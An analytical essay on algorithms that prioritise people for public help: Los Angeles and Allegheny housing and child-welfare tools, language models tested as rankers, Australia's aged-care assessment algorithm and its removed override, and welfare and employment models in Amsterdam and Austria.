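Los Angeles kept using the questionnaire for adults while the researchers worked on a replacement. They reweighted the existing questions to predict adverse events and dropped those that added little, leaving 19. They also adjusted the data for the effect of housing that some people had already received, to avoid the error that Zhang and Coston describe. The new scoring was 11 percent more accurate, which would raise an accuracy of 0.55, for example, to about 0.61, which is still weak. Fairness improved more. The gap with white clients in how often the tool missed people who later had an adverse event fell from 5.9 to 0.7 percent for Black clients and from 3.2 to 0.2 percent for Latino clients.

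Homeless people and service staff rewrote most of the questions. The researchers advised case managers not to ask the questions at a first meeting and to hold the interview in private. They also advised against setting a minimum score for housing. They stressed that the score shows who is most at risk but not which kind of housing would suit each person, since some people with high scores may manage with short-term help and some with low scores may need permanent support.

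The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) reported that a city council member had introduced a motion citing the outlet's investigation from a year earlier, and that LAHSA was taking steps towards reform. By April 2026 the county was training staff on a 19-item form for adults. Los Angeles County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) says the form replaces the VI-SPDAT and assesses vulnerability to adverse events, so it is very probably the researchers' tool or one closely related to it.

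A score is only one of the conditions for getting a home. The Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) listed it alongside enrolment in a programme and having documents ready. Asking for documents in advance helps an agency fill a vacant unit quickly, but it disadvantages people who are too ill to collect them, and they may be the most vulnerable on the list.

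The supply of homes matters more to most applicants than the order of the queue. On 11 June 2026 HUD announced that it would immediately suspend all its funding for Los Angeles's homelessness system. LAHSA (2026) counted 7,545 households that this funding was serving, including 6,221 in permanent supportive housing. If those households lost their homes, many would join the queue.

### Does Allegheny's tool measure need or public cost?

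The county housing tool that Kuo and colleagues studied replaces most of these questions with administrative records. They don't name the county, but they work in Pittsburgh and live in the county they studied, so the tool is probably Allegheny County's Allegheny Housing Assessment. Using records leaves less room for coaching, but it also makes an applicant's priority depend on which public services have records on them.

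The tool predicts frequent emergency room visits, psychiatric hospital stays and jail bookings. These outcomes are usually bad for the person, and they all cost public services money. Only people with high need and low costs, or the reverse, can show whether the tool measures need or cost.

Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people: 12 who were or had been homeless, 5 who worked for non-profit services and 4 county workers. They showed each participant eight comic strips about how the county had built and used the tool. Each strip had a blank panel for the participant's own ideas, followed by the county's actual choice. This let people with no technical background comment on specific decisions, such as which outcomes to predict.

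Several participants described cases in which a person's need did not match their cost to public services. County workers expected some people to go to the emergency room to get out of the cold, which raises public costs but doesn't mean they are ill. One worker described a person who visits the emergency room every week, then stops and turns out to have moved into a tent, where their health has probably got worse. A medical outreach worker was most worried about people who eat from garbage cans and never enter a psychiatric hospital. Another county worker knew a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored 3 out of 10.

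A formerly homeless participant thought the county was giving priority to "people that are causing problems for others in society". A service provider suspected that the tool measured "financial cost to systems that have power" more than harm to people, but said these might be the best proxies available. On this evidence, the tool identifies people whose needs lead them to use expensive public services and tends to miss people with similar needs who don't use them. The county probably counts only hospital stays paid for by Medicaid because those are the ones in its records, so this pattern doesn't show that it set out to save money.

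The outcome in the Los Angeles study has much the same weakness, but it includes deaths, which reveal harm even when the person never sought help or the death costs the county little. Allegheny could check its own scores by seeing how many of the homeless people who died had scored too low for housing. Deaths are too rare, though, to be the only outcome a model predicts.

The interviews are better evidence of how the tool can fail than of how often it does. Kuo and colleagues recruited homeless participants through county workers and service providers, so the study probably missed many of the people who avoid services altogether. Participants also disagreed about whether the model should consider race. After learning that it doesn't, one service provider asked how the county could call it fair, while an African American homeless participant thought race should not affect priority. Staff complained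 that they had lost their say. They used to discuss the old questionnaire's contents at least once a year, but those conversations stopped when the county adopted the model.

Some participants objected to making people wait until they were badly harmed. One provider argued that a young woman newly on the streets could be in more danger than someone who had lived there for years, yet would score close to zero. A county worker suggested a second route to help for people who were fairly stable and needed only a little support, which raises the question of whether the worst-off person should always come first.

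### The worst-off or the most helped

An agency can rank people by how badly off they are or by how much a home would improve their lives. Let Y be an outcome for which higher is better, such as whether a person has stable housing two years from now. Y(0) is that outcome if the person gets no place and Y(1) is the outcome if they do. For a person with characteristics x, the expected benefit is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

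Ranking by need puts people with the lowest expected Y(0) first. Ranking by benefit puts people with the largest difference first.

Suppose Ana has a 10 percent chance of being in stable housing in two years if she doesn't get a housing place, and a 30 percent chance if she does. Ben's chance is 40 percent without a place and 85 percent with one. Ana is worse off, but a place raises her chance by 20 percentage points and Ben's by 45. Now suppose there are 100 people like each of them and 100 places. Ranking by need gives all the places to people like Ana, and about 70 of the 200 people end up in stable housing. Ranking by benefit gives the places to people like Ben, and about 95 do. That is 25 more people in stable housing, but everyone like Ana is left with a 10 percent chance.

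The ranking could change with the choice of outcome. If Y is surviving the next two years, a place might raise Ana's chance from 90 to 96 percent and Ben's from 99 to 99.5 percent. Ana would then come first by either rule. An agency that wants to rank by benefit still has to decide which benefit it means, and return to homelessness is easier to find in its records than most of the alternatives.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) that policies often require caseworkers to help the most vulnerable people first, while the outcomes used to judge their work favour helping those who would benefit most. In earlier research, Pokharel, Das and Fowler found that caseworkers sometimes used their discretion to give intensive services to less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from them. Austria's employment service planned to use a score of jobseekers' prospects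 in a similar way.

In 2019, Kube, Das and Fowler used administrative data to predict which households would become homeless again within two years, and studied what would happen if an agency matched households to the programmes where they were likely to do best. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) notes that the matching also disadvantaged some recipients. This is difficult to avoid with a fixed number of places, because moving one household into a better programme usually means moving another out. The household that loses its place may be worse off to begin with, and a fall in the total number of people returning to homelessness does little to help its members.

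Ranking people by predicted benefit can also penalise them for failings in the service. If supportive housing has too few psychiatric staff, residents with schizophrenia will do badly there, and a model trained on their outcomes will predict little benefit for the next applicant with schizophrenia. That applicant would then move down the list. The ranking would also hide the staff shortage, because fewer people with schizophrenia would be in the programme to reveal it.

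These predictions are also harder to make than predictions of need. Nobody observes the same person both with and without a home, so a model has to compare people who got a place with similar people who did not. If caseworkers chose partly on things they never wrote down, such as how determined someone seemed, the estimated effect of housing will include differences that existed before anyone was housed.

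The fairness objection is strong enough that an agency should not rank people by benefit without saying who would lose. But ranking by need also has losers, such as the 25 people in the example, and they are less visible because nobody predicted what a home would have done for them. An agency could also split its places between the two rules, much as Moon and Guha describe reserving shares for different categories.

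### Language models as rankers

People disagree about which households should get scarce housing, and a prediction can sway their choices. In a 2022 experiment that Pokharel and colleagues summarise, Kube and others asked 458 online participants to choose between pairs of homeless households for transitional housing, a longer and more intensive programme than an emergency shelter. Some saw only basic facts about each household, while others also saw whether its risk of becoming homeless again was low, medium or high. Some participants tended to favour the higher-risk household and others the lower-risk one. Seeing the predictions strengthened these tendencies and nudged undecided people towards the lower-risk household.

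Pokharel and colleagues gave the same ten pairs of households to eight language models, ten times each, partly because they expected busy caseworkers to start asking such models for advice. Given only the basic facts, the models chose the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others, much as people had. Given only the risk predictions, seven of the eight consistently chose the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose the higher-risk one. An agency that switched models could therefore reverse its priorities without changing its written policy.

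The study calls a preference for the lower-risk household "outcome-oriented", but ranking by low risk is different from ranking by benefit. A household whose risk would fall only from 5 to 4 percent is low-risk and gains almost nothing, so a model that favours such households may be choosing those who need the place least.

The second part of the study used real questionnaire answers from St. Louis. To keep them confidential, the researchers ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers. Each model compared about 40 percent of all possible pairs of households, and an algorithm turned those choices into a full ranking. The researchers then repeated the process and measured how well each model's two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

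| Households | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second | Llama against VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek against VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18 and −0.19 | 0.12 and 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07 and −0.20 | 0.22 and 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15 and −0.16 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

A family could easily be near the top of one list and near the bottom of the next, although nothing about the family had changed. Unanswered questions were among the strongest influences on several of the rankings, so a person who declined to discuss a painful subject might move up or down for no good reason.

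The disagreement between runs is a more serious problem than the weak agreement with the VI-SPDAT, which is a poor standard. The prompt also asked which household to "prioritize" for transitional housing without telling the model to choose the more vulnerable one, so some of the disagreement with the VI-SPDAT may reflect a different goal. Another test was how well each ranking matched the households that actually received intensive help. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT did better than either model, with an accuracy of about 0.69 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. For families and young people, every ranking was close to chance. No ranking could have matched caseworkers' decisions perfectly, because those decisions also depend on which homes happen to be free.

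These were small models even when the study appeared, and much stronger ones exist now, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The method for testing one remains useful. In the 2026 follow-up, Pokharel and colleagues separate two kinds of consistency. One is whether repeated runs give similar rankings. The other is whether a model's choices within one run fit together. If a model prefers household A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking can satisfy all three choices, and someone's place will depend on how the algorithm happens to break the circle. The test counts such circles, T, and compares them with the largest number possible, T_max:

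ζ = 1 − T / T_max

A model with no circular groups of three has a ζ of 1. A model that chose at random between each pair of people would make about a quarter of all groups of three circular and have a ζ close to 0. In the follow-up's data, the share of circular groups stayed about the same as the list grew, so an agency could estimate ζ from a sample of 30 people before ranking hundreds.

Of the three small models in the follow-up, Llama was the most consistent within a run on all four datasets, which included hospital emergency patients as well as homeless households. Qwen was the most consistent between runs but had the most circular rankings in three of the four datasets. An agency that ran only one of the tests could pick a model that fails the other. Even together, the tests can't detect a consistent bias, as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model that always chose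 the household costing the county the most money would pass both perfectly.

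## When caseworkers may depart from the score

A caseworker who has met a household may notice an error that no consistency test would reveal. The county worker who knew the man with schizophrenia in the abandoned houses could tell that his score of 3 out of 10 was far too low. An override is one way to add that knowledge to the ranking.

Caseworkers can also override the score for reasons that an agency is right to exclude, such as prejudice, fondness for a particular client or a wish to clear a backlog.

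Even perceptive and fair caseworkers can make a list worse if most of the scores are already right. Suppose a model assigns 1,000 people to levels of care and gets 100 of them wrong, and caseworkers correct 60 of those 100. If they also wrongly change 5 percent of the 900 correct levels, they add 45 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 85. If they wrongly change 10 percent, they add 90 errors, and the total rises to 130. Let e be the share of levels the model gets wrong, d the share of those that caseworkers correct, and f the share of correct levels that they spoil. Overrides reduce the number of errors only if

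d × e > f × (1 − e)

With e at 10 percent and d at 60 percent, f has to stay below about 6.7 percent. This limit counts all errors equally. If the 60 corrected people would otherwise have received too little help, and the 90 new errors gave people slightly more than they needed, the overrides would still leave the people on the list better off, but the agency would pay for the extra help in both groups.

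Few agencies know their own d or f. Australia removed the override from its home-care assessments in 2025, apparently without having measured either.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Older Australians who want government-funded help at home first need an assessment. An assessor visits or telephones, asks about the person's health and daily life, and enters the answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The form's algorithm, which the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes as rules-based, classifies people into funding levels. A separate algorithm sets their priority. An official called an assessment delegate then issues the formal decision.

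Internal documents released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) under freedom of information law explain how the funding algorithm works. It starts with what the person can do unaided, then accounts for how well their existing help meets their needs, and finally for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complicated than that of somebody with similar abilities and help. The published legal rules set out the first two steps but not the third, which consists of regression equations that combine weighted factors into a number.

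The new Aged Care Act and its home-care programme, Support at Home, took effect on 1 November 2025. Since then, assessors who recommend ongoing help at home have had to accept the level that the algorithm produces. Under the department's manual, for example, they should not change a level 3 result to level 4. They can still depart from the result to recommend a different kind of care, such as a short course of restorative care, end-of-life care or a place in a residential home. The department published this version of the manual the day before the programme began, and its managers phoned the assessment organisations to explain the limits.

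The override button remains in the software, and anyone who uses it must give a reason. But the department told its staff that it would monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessment organisations when managing their contracts. Those contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, so the organisations have good reason to discourage their assessors from using the button. The staff guidance makes no exception for First Nations people, although it advises assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests within the form.

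Assessors still control what goes into the form. The department says they exercise clinical judgement by choosing among 11 validated tests and recording the answers well. But at the inquiry's hearing in Canberra on 1 April 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Public Hearings*), officials confirmed that the algorithm does not use notes typed into the free-text fields (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*). Assessors use those notes to write a support plan, which helps the person decide how to use the funding.

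Suppose an assessor notes that the daughter who provides most of a client's care is about to move abroad. Unless one of the fixed questions covers this, the client may get a plan that accounts for the move but too little money to carry it out.

David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the delegate was for if the delegate couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, called the delegate "a point of check and balance" who confirms that the assessor has filled in the form as trained. This check is useful because a wrong answer on the form can produce a wrong level. But if every answer is right and the level is still too low for the person, the delegate can't raise it.

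### What the 2023 trial could support

When assessors asked how anyone could know the algorithm would give the correct result, the department's suggested answer was that it was "built on data from over 22,000 assessments". The assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The department hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the trial. The firm's report, which is among the released documents, gives much narrower support than the department's answer implies.

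Taylor Fry examined only whether the 22,002 assessments were fit for building a classification system. It did not review the model, and its scope did not include judging whether the algorithm would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024-25, and it thought it prudent to run any such system for a period before letting it determine funding. It urged the department not to rely solely on its opinion.

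The data had gaps too. Fewer than 3 percent of participants, at most about 660 people, completed each of the tests for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most people did not meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that these were important. A model built on such data may have less information about people with dementia or depression, who may also find it hardest to explain what help they need.

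Taylor Fry understood that the department would do substantial further testing, and that the results would inform how far a human kept the final say. But officials told the April hearing that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget to remove the override. That decision cannot have been based on the more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25 that the department later cited to defend the algorithm.

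The earlier trials could not show what would happen without an override, because assessors had one. Flinders University oversaw a small trial in 2022 in which actors played the older people. According to the Aged Care Guide, senators later learned that the department had never trialled the algorithm itself before introducing it. The large 2023 trial is consistent with this, because its main purpose was to collect data for refining the classification system.

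Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people will need or what happens to them. This is a serious gap. The article also argues that errors in the 11 tests compound when the algorithm combines them, which is less certain, since errors in different tests can partly cancel out. Errors matter most for someone near the boundary between two levels, where a small one can change the funding.

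According to Open Forum, experts scored how much support a person would need based on that person's answers. If so, the algorithm imitates the typical judgement of experts who had only the answers. A defender could reasonably say that this is more reliable than the opinion of whichever assessor happens to visit, but an assessor in the person's home can see things that those experts could not.

### The case for removing discretion

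Greg Pugh, who runs the department's home-support division, told the senators that the old system gave people with similar clinical needs very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024-25, assessors put 20 to 25 percent of home-care packages at level four, the highest, but the share reached 60 percent in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said that some people had received more funding than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion that had built up unspent in the old programme.

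The regional figures are good evidence of a problem, because regional differences in residents' age and health seem unlikely to explain such a large gap on their own. A fixed rule protects people from getting less than a neighbour with the same needs because their assessor was strict, which they might never learn had happened. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may also leave funding unspent when local providers have no staff or to save it in case their health gets worse.

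The department points out that funding is limited, so a generous assessor may help one client but leave less for others. Overrides also take time, and in October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals.

But the new system has not yet made funding consistent. The department did not reassess people who moved over from the old packages, which Atkinson said would have been impractical. Someone who moved over can therefore have quite different funding from a new applicant with the same needs. A fixed rule can also repeat the same mistake in every case. If it gives too little to people with dementia who live alone, asking for another assessor won't help them.

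The department could have reduced the differences between assessors without removing their discretion by requiring a reason and a second signature for each override, and by questioning organisations whose override rates were unusually high. It already prompted assessors for a reason and planned to monitor use.

Open Forum raises the possibility that the algorithm gives people systematically less than experts would. The department could test this fairly cheaply by having assessors record the level they would choose for a random sample of clients before seeing the algorithm's result. If the assessors' levels were higher than the algorithm's in some cases and lower in others, the algorithm would mainly be removing inconsistency. If they were nearly always higher, it would also be saving money, and the government would need to defend that openly.

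### Why review results are not an error rate

People who disagree with their level have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. By the April hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests for internal review since November. It had finished 181 reviews, and 24 of them (13 percent) had changed the decision.

The algorithm's overall error rate could be lower than 13 percent, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a poor result. It could also be higher, because someone who is frail or confused may not manage a written request in four weeks. If assessments continued at their 2024-25 pace, only about 1 in 100 people asked for a review. Reviewers presumably have to apply the same legal criteria as the delegate. If so, they can correct a wrong answer on the form but not a criterion that suits the person badly.

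In later figures, the share of decisions the department changed depends heavily on which cases are counted. By the time the Senate was considering a bill to restore the override, the Aged Care Guide reported that the department had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The department had changed 24 percent of all these cases, but 59 percent of those it decided on their merits. It is unclear which percentage to compare with the 13 percent from April, because the 181 finished reviews may have included withdrawn requests.

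None of these figures shows how often an assessor would have chosen a different level. At the April hearing, officials couldn't say how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

### Editing the answers instead of the result

As complaints grew, the department focused more on how assessors filled in the form. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* quotes the independent MP Monique Ryan, who said the department had "missed the point" by blaming assessors for inappropriate results. The department then introduced post-assessment editing. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* cites an expert who thought this created inefficiencies while avoiding deeper questions about the tool.

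Editing answers is useful when an assessor has ticked the wrong box. But an assessor who thinks the level is too low, and can't change it directly, has a reason to look for answers that would raise it. Honest corrections and disguised overrides would look the same in the records. Los Angeles had a similar problem with coached answers to its housing questionnaire. Openly recorded overrides would at least let the department see which people the algorithm seems to misjudge and whether some assessors raise everybody's level.

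### The Senate's bill and the minister's alternative

In June 2026 the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the IAT. Egan (2026) reported in *Human oversight not part of IAT review as Senator Ruston proposes new laws* that the review would not consider human oversight. The same month, Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced the bill to restore the override. The Coalition, the Greens and Pocock supported it, and Egan reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) that it passed the Senate despite the governing Labor Party's opposition.

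According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. It would also require more transparent decision notices and allow backdated reassessments for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025. An override that can only raise a person's level protects clients from a strict assessor, but it would make the programme more expensive and would probably bring back some of the old differences between regions. A department worried about over-generous assessors could understandably object. Allowing overrides in both directions would partly answer that objection, but some clients would then receive less than the algorithm had given them.

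Before the vote, the government said it would introduce human intervention for "outlier" cases. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, described a way for someone within the system to escalate an assessment that had not captured a person's needs (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026). Rae expected it to apply to very few assessments. That may prove right, but it is hard to know without a measure of how often assessors disagree with the algorithm.

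### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The law still gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that used automation to claim welfare debts. One called for routes to review, plain explanations and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and the other for a body to monitor and audit them.

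The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that the algorithm "is not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are partly fair, because the equations are simple enough for an expert to check but the department had not published them. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a person's result.

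The department responded that the 2023 trial and the 200,000 later assessments had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman's findings support giving people a way to correct a bad result, but the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong.

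The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its narrower plan for complex cases. The government expects to open its review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, fourteen months after assessors lost the power to change a level. It has also announced an independent review of both the funding and the priority algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

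### Hotline screeners who could overrule the score

Allegheny County's hotline screeners see a score that predicts a child's removal from home, but they can recommend a different action, a freedom that Australia's assessors lost. For the highest scores, the tool recommends an investigation by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a mistake in the county's software to compare how screeners responded to correct and incorrect scores. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low, and nobody had told them. The researchers later worked out what each score should have been.

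Screeners paid attention to the tool, since their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the call and could read many of the same records, so a low score for a family with an alarming history would have looked odd. In the earlier formula, their d was higher than their f.

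This is strong evidence because screeners didn't know they were taking part in a test. But a score counted as "wrong" only if it differed from what the model would have produced with the correct data. Screeners who notice such errors may still miss a correctly calculated forecast of removal that misrepresents the danger to the child.

### Racial gaps with and without the screeners

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of screening decisions in the county and interviewed the screeners. They compared the screeners' decisions with an estimate of which children the county would have investigated if it had acted on the scores alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percent with screeners making the decisions, and would have been 20 percent with the algorithm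 alone. The screeners said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

Rittenhouse and colleagues, by contrast, credited the *tool* with reducing racial disparities in the same county. The two results are compatible because that study compared screening before and after the tool's launch, while Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with the tool acting alone. Together, the results suggest that screeners using the tool produced smaller disparities than either would have alone.

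A smaller gap is good for Black families if the screeners spared them needless investigations, but bad for Black children if reports of real danger were dismissed. The study's findings on accuracy were more mixed than its findings on race, and any check of accuracy against later removals shares the weakness of the tool's own target. The algorithm-alone figure is also simulated, because Allegheny never let the score decide every case.

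### Immediate safety and long-term removal

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed staff at the agency and watched them work. They found that screeners use what the caller has just said to judge whether the child is safe now, while the model uses records to forecast removal within two years.

Suppose a caller reports that a parent has left a baby alone overnight. The family is new to the county and has few records there, so the score may be low, but a screener would send somebody at once. Another caller reports that a teenager has missed some school. That family has had years of contact with public services, so the score may be high although nobody is in immediate danger. A screener who overrides both scores could be right about safety in both cases. But if a court later removes the teenager from home and not the baby,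 an evaluation based on removals would count both overrides as mistakes.

Caseworkers' discretion is hard to judge by the model's own target. An agency that does so will treat staff as making errors whenever they pursue a different goal from the model's, even when their goal is closer to the agency's stated one. The screeners also felt organisational pressure over how they used the tool, which influenced how much they relied on it.

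### What happened when workers got a score

The Allegheny studies had to rely on a software fault, a simulation and interviews. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a US child protection agency. The teams who decided which reports to investigate saw risk scores only for randomly selected children. The trial covered more than 4,000 children, and the teams always made the final decision.

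Children whose teams saw the score went on to have fewer hospital visits for injuries, and racial disparities narrowed. The fall in injuries is better evidence than a fall in removals would have been. Notes from the teams' meetings suggest that those with the score concentrated more on the details of the allegation, perhaps because the score had already summarised the family's history. The improvement did not come from teams simply investigating the highest scorers.

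The trial supports giving workers a score they are free to reject. It can't show what would have happened if the score had been binding, because no group of children had their cases decided that way. It also took place at a single agency, and other agencies may have less experienced staff or heavier caseloads.

The evidence from bail courts is less encouraging. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about releasing defendants before trial. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking but uninformative events.

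### When an override helps the person on the list

The evidence favours discretion most clearly where staff knew something the model didn't and could easily use it. Allegheny's screeners, for example, had just listened to the caller. Most of the bail judges presumably had some extra information too, but they used it badly, so extra information alone is not enough. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study also corrected little of the model's error, perhaps because they saw patients one at a time and could not easily see that a whole group was scoring too low.

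Overrides seem better suited to correcting unusual cases than to making up for a model that predicts the wrong target. A caseworker can correct a score that misjudges one family because of a missing record. But if the model misjudges thousands of people in the same way, every caseworker would have to notice the pattern and correct for it each time. Changing the target is more reliable, and it doesn't depend on which caseworker a person gets.

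The effect of an override also depends on what the tool is for. In fraud checks and child-protection investigations, letting caseworkers dismiss a high score can spare someone a needless investigation, but letting them investigate a low scorer exposes that person to their suspicions. In home care, overriding the score to raise someone's funding usually helps that person, but someone else may wait longer if the budget is fixed. An agency could reasonably require staff to give stronger reasons for the kind of override that could do more harm.

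Australia's assessors spend up to three hours with a client who has complex needs, so they are likely to learn things that an algorithm misses, though they will notice less in the assessments done by telephone, which are about 24 percent of the total. They work in better conditions than a hotline screener does, and the Allegheny results make it plausible that at least some of their overrides would be improvements. The old regional differences are an equally good reason to expect that others would not be. The department could begin to estimate how often overrides would be improvements if the review route that opens in January records every request, including rejected ones, along with the assessor's preferred level and what later happened to the person.

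## Who chooses the objective and what consultation changes

A caseworker who overrides a score changes the result for one person, but other people have already decided what the system is for, seldom all at once. Statutes and budgets usually set the outline, and contractors and data scientists decide much of the rest, perhaps without thinking of it as policy.

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), went through all these stages when it developed AMAS, a model that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work. Parliament had given the service several goals. The Supreme Administrative Court's judgment *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) records that the service must match workers with jobs efficiently and economically, but must also offer suitable support to groups at particular risk of unemployment. These duties conflict when the people most at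 risk are also the hardest to place.

Budget pressure favoured efficiency as the goal. Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, traces the idea to about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the money for training and similar programmes. Belakowitsch (2021), an opposition MP, said in parliament that the service's governing board later voted to introduce the model. A private company built the model. Marte-Huainigg's (2020) training slides for the service's staff, *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, credit the cutoffs between groups of jobseekers to the research firm Synthesis Forschung and list the service's own exceptions separately.

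The available data determined other parts of the model. It used only three levels of education. *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit* (Allhutter et al., 2021) points out that it also counted care duties only for women. In late 2019 the service gave its advisers scripted answers to questions jobseekers might ask. A jobseeker could dispute their own classification, and the adviser had to record the disagreement, but neither could use this procedure to dispute the strategy behind the classification.

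Researchers, too, often get involved after these choices have been made. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) observes that researchers studying how to allocate scarce help mostly take the terms of the problem as given. They look for the best way to use a fixed capacity and seldom ask whether more staff or better data would do more good.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair welfare model and asked claimants for their views. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the effort, drawing on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants.

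When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can send it to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model it hoped would eventually take over from caseworkers in choosing whom to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more applications with errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

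The city and honest applicants agreed on many of these aims. But the city did not choose the wider welfare system. A spokesperson told the journalists that national welfare law "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish", which limited what Amsterdam could do differently.

Fraud investigators and data scientists developed the model together. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations to predict which applications were likely to contain significant errors. The model's predictions therefore depended on what investigators had looked for and found before. The team used an explainable boosting machine, which, roughly speaking, adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a person's score. The 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The team left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided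 stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

A high score only flagged an application for human review. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third employee would decide on the benefit. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged.

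The city defined a fair model as one that was equally likely to wrongly flag applicants from different groups for investigation. The first version failed this test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men, even though it used neither nationality nor sex as an input. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

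To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. Among applicants whom investigators had found to have made significant errors, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. In an invented example, investigators find errors in 40 of 100 non-Western applicants with a certain kind of record. If each of those 40 counts as half a person, the data contain 20 errors among 80 people, and the error rate the model learns for such records falls from 40 to 25 percent. After the reweighting, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

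Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that treating two broad groups equally could hide unequal treatment of smaller groups within them, such as migrant women. The city went ahead with a pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, in which the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications while a member of staff reviewed the same ones.

According to the Pulitzer Center account, the model flagged more people than the old method and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. Bias had also returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The journalists found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a difference the city had not tested for.

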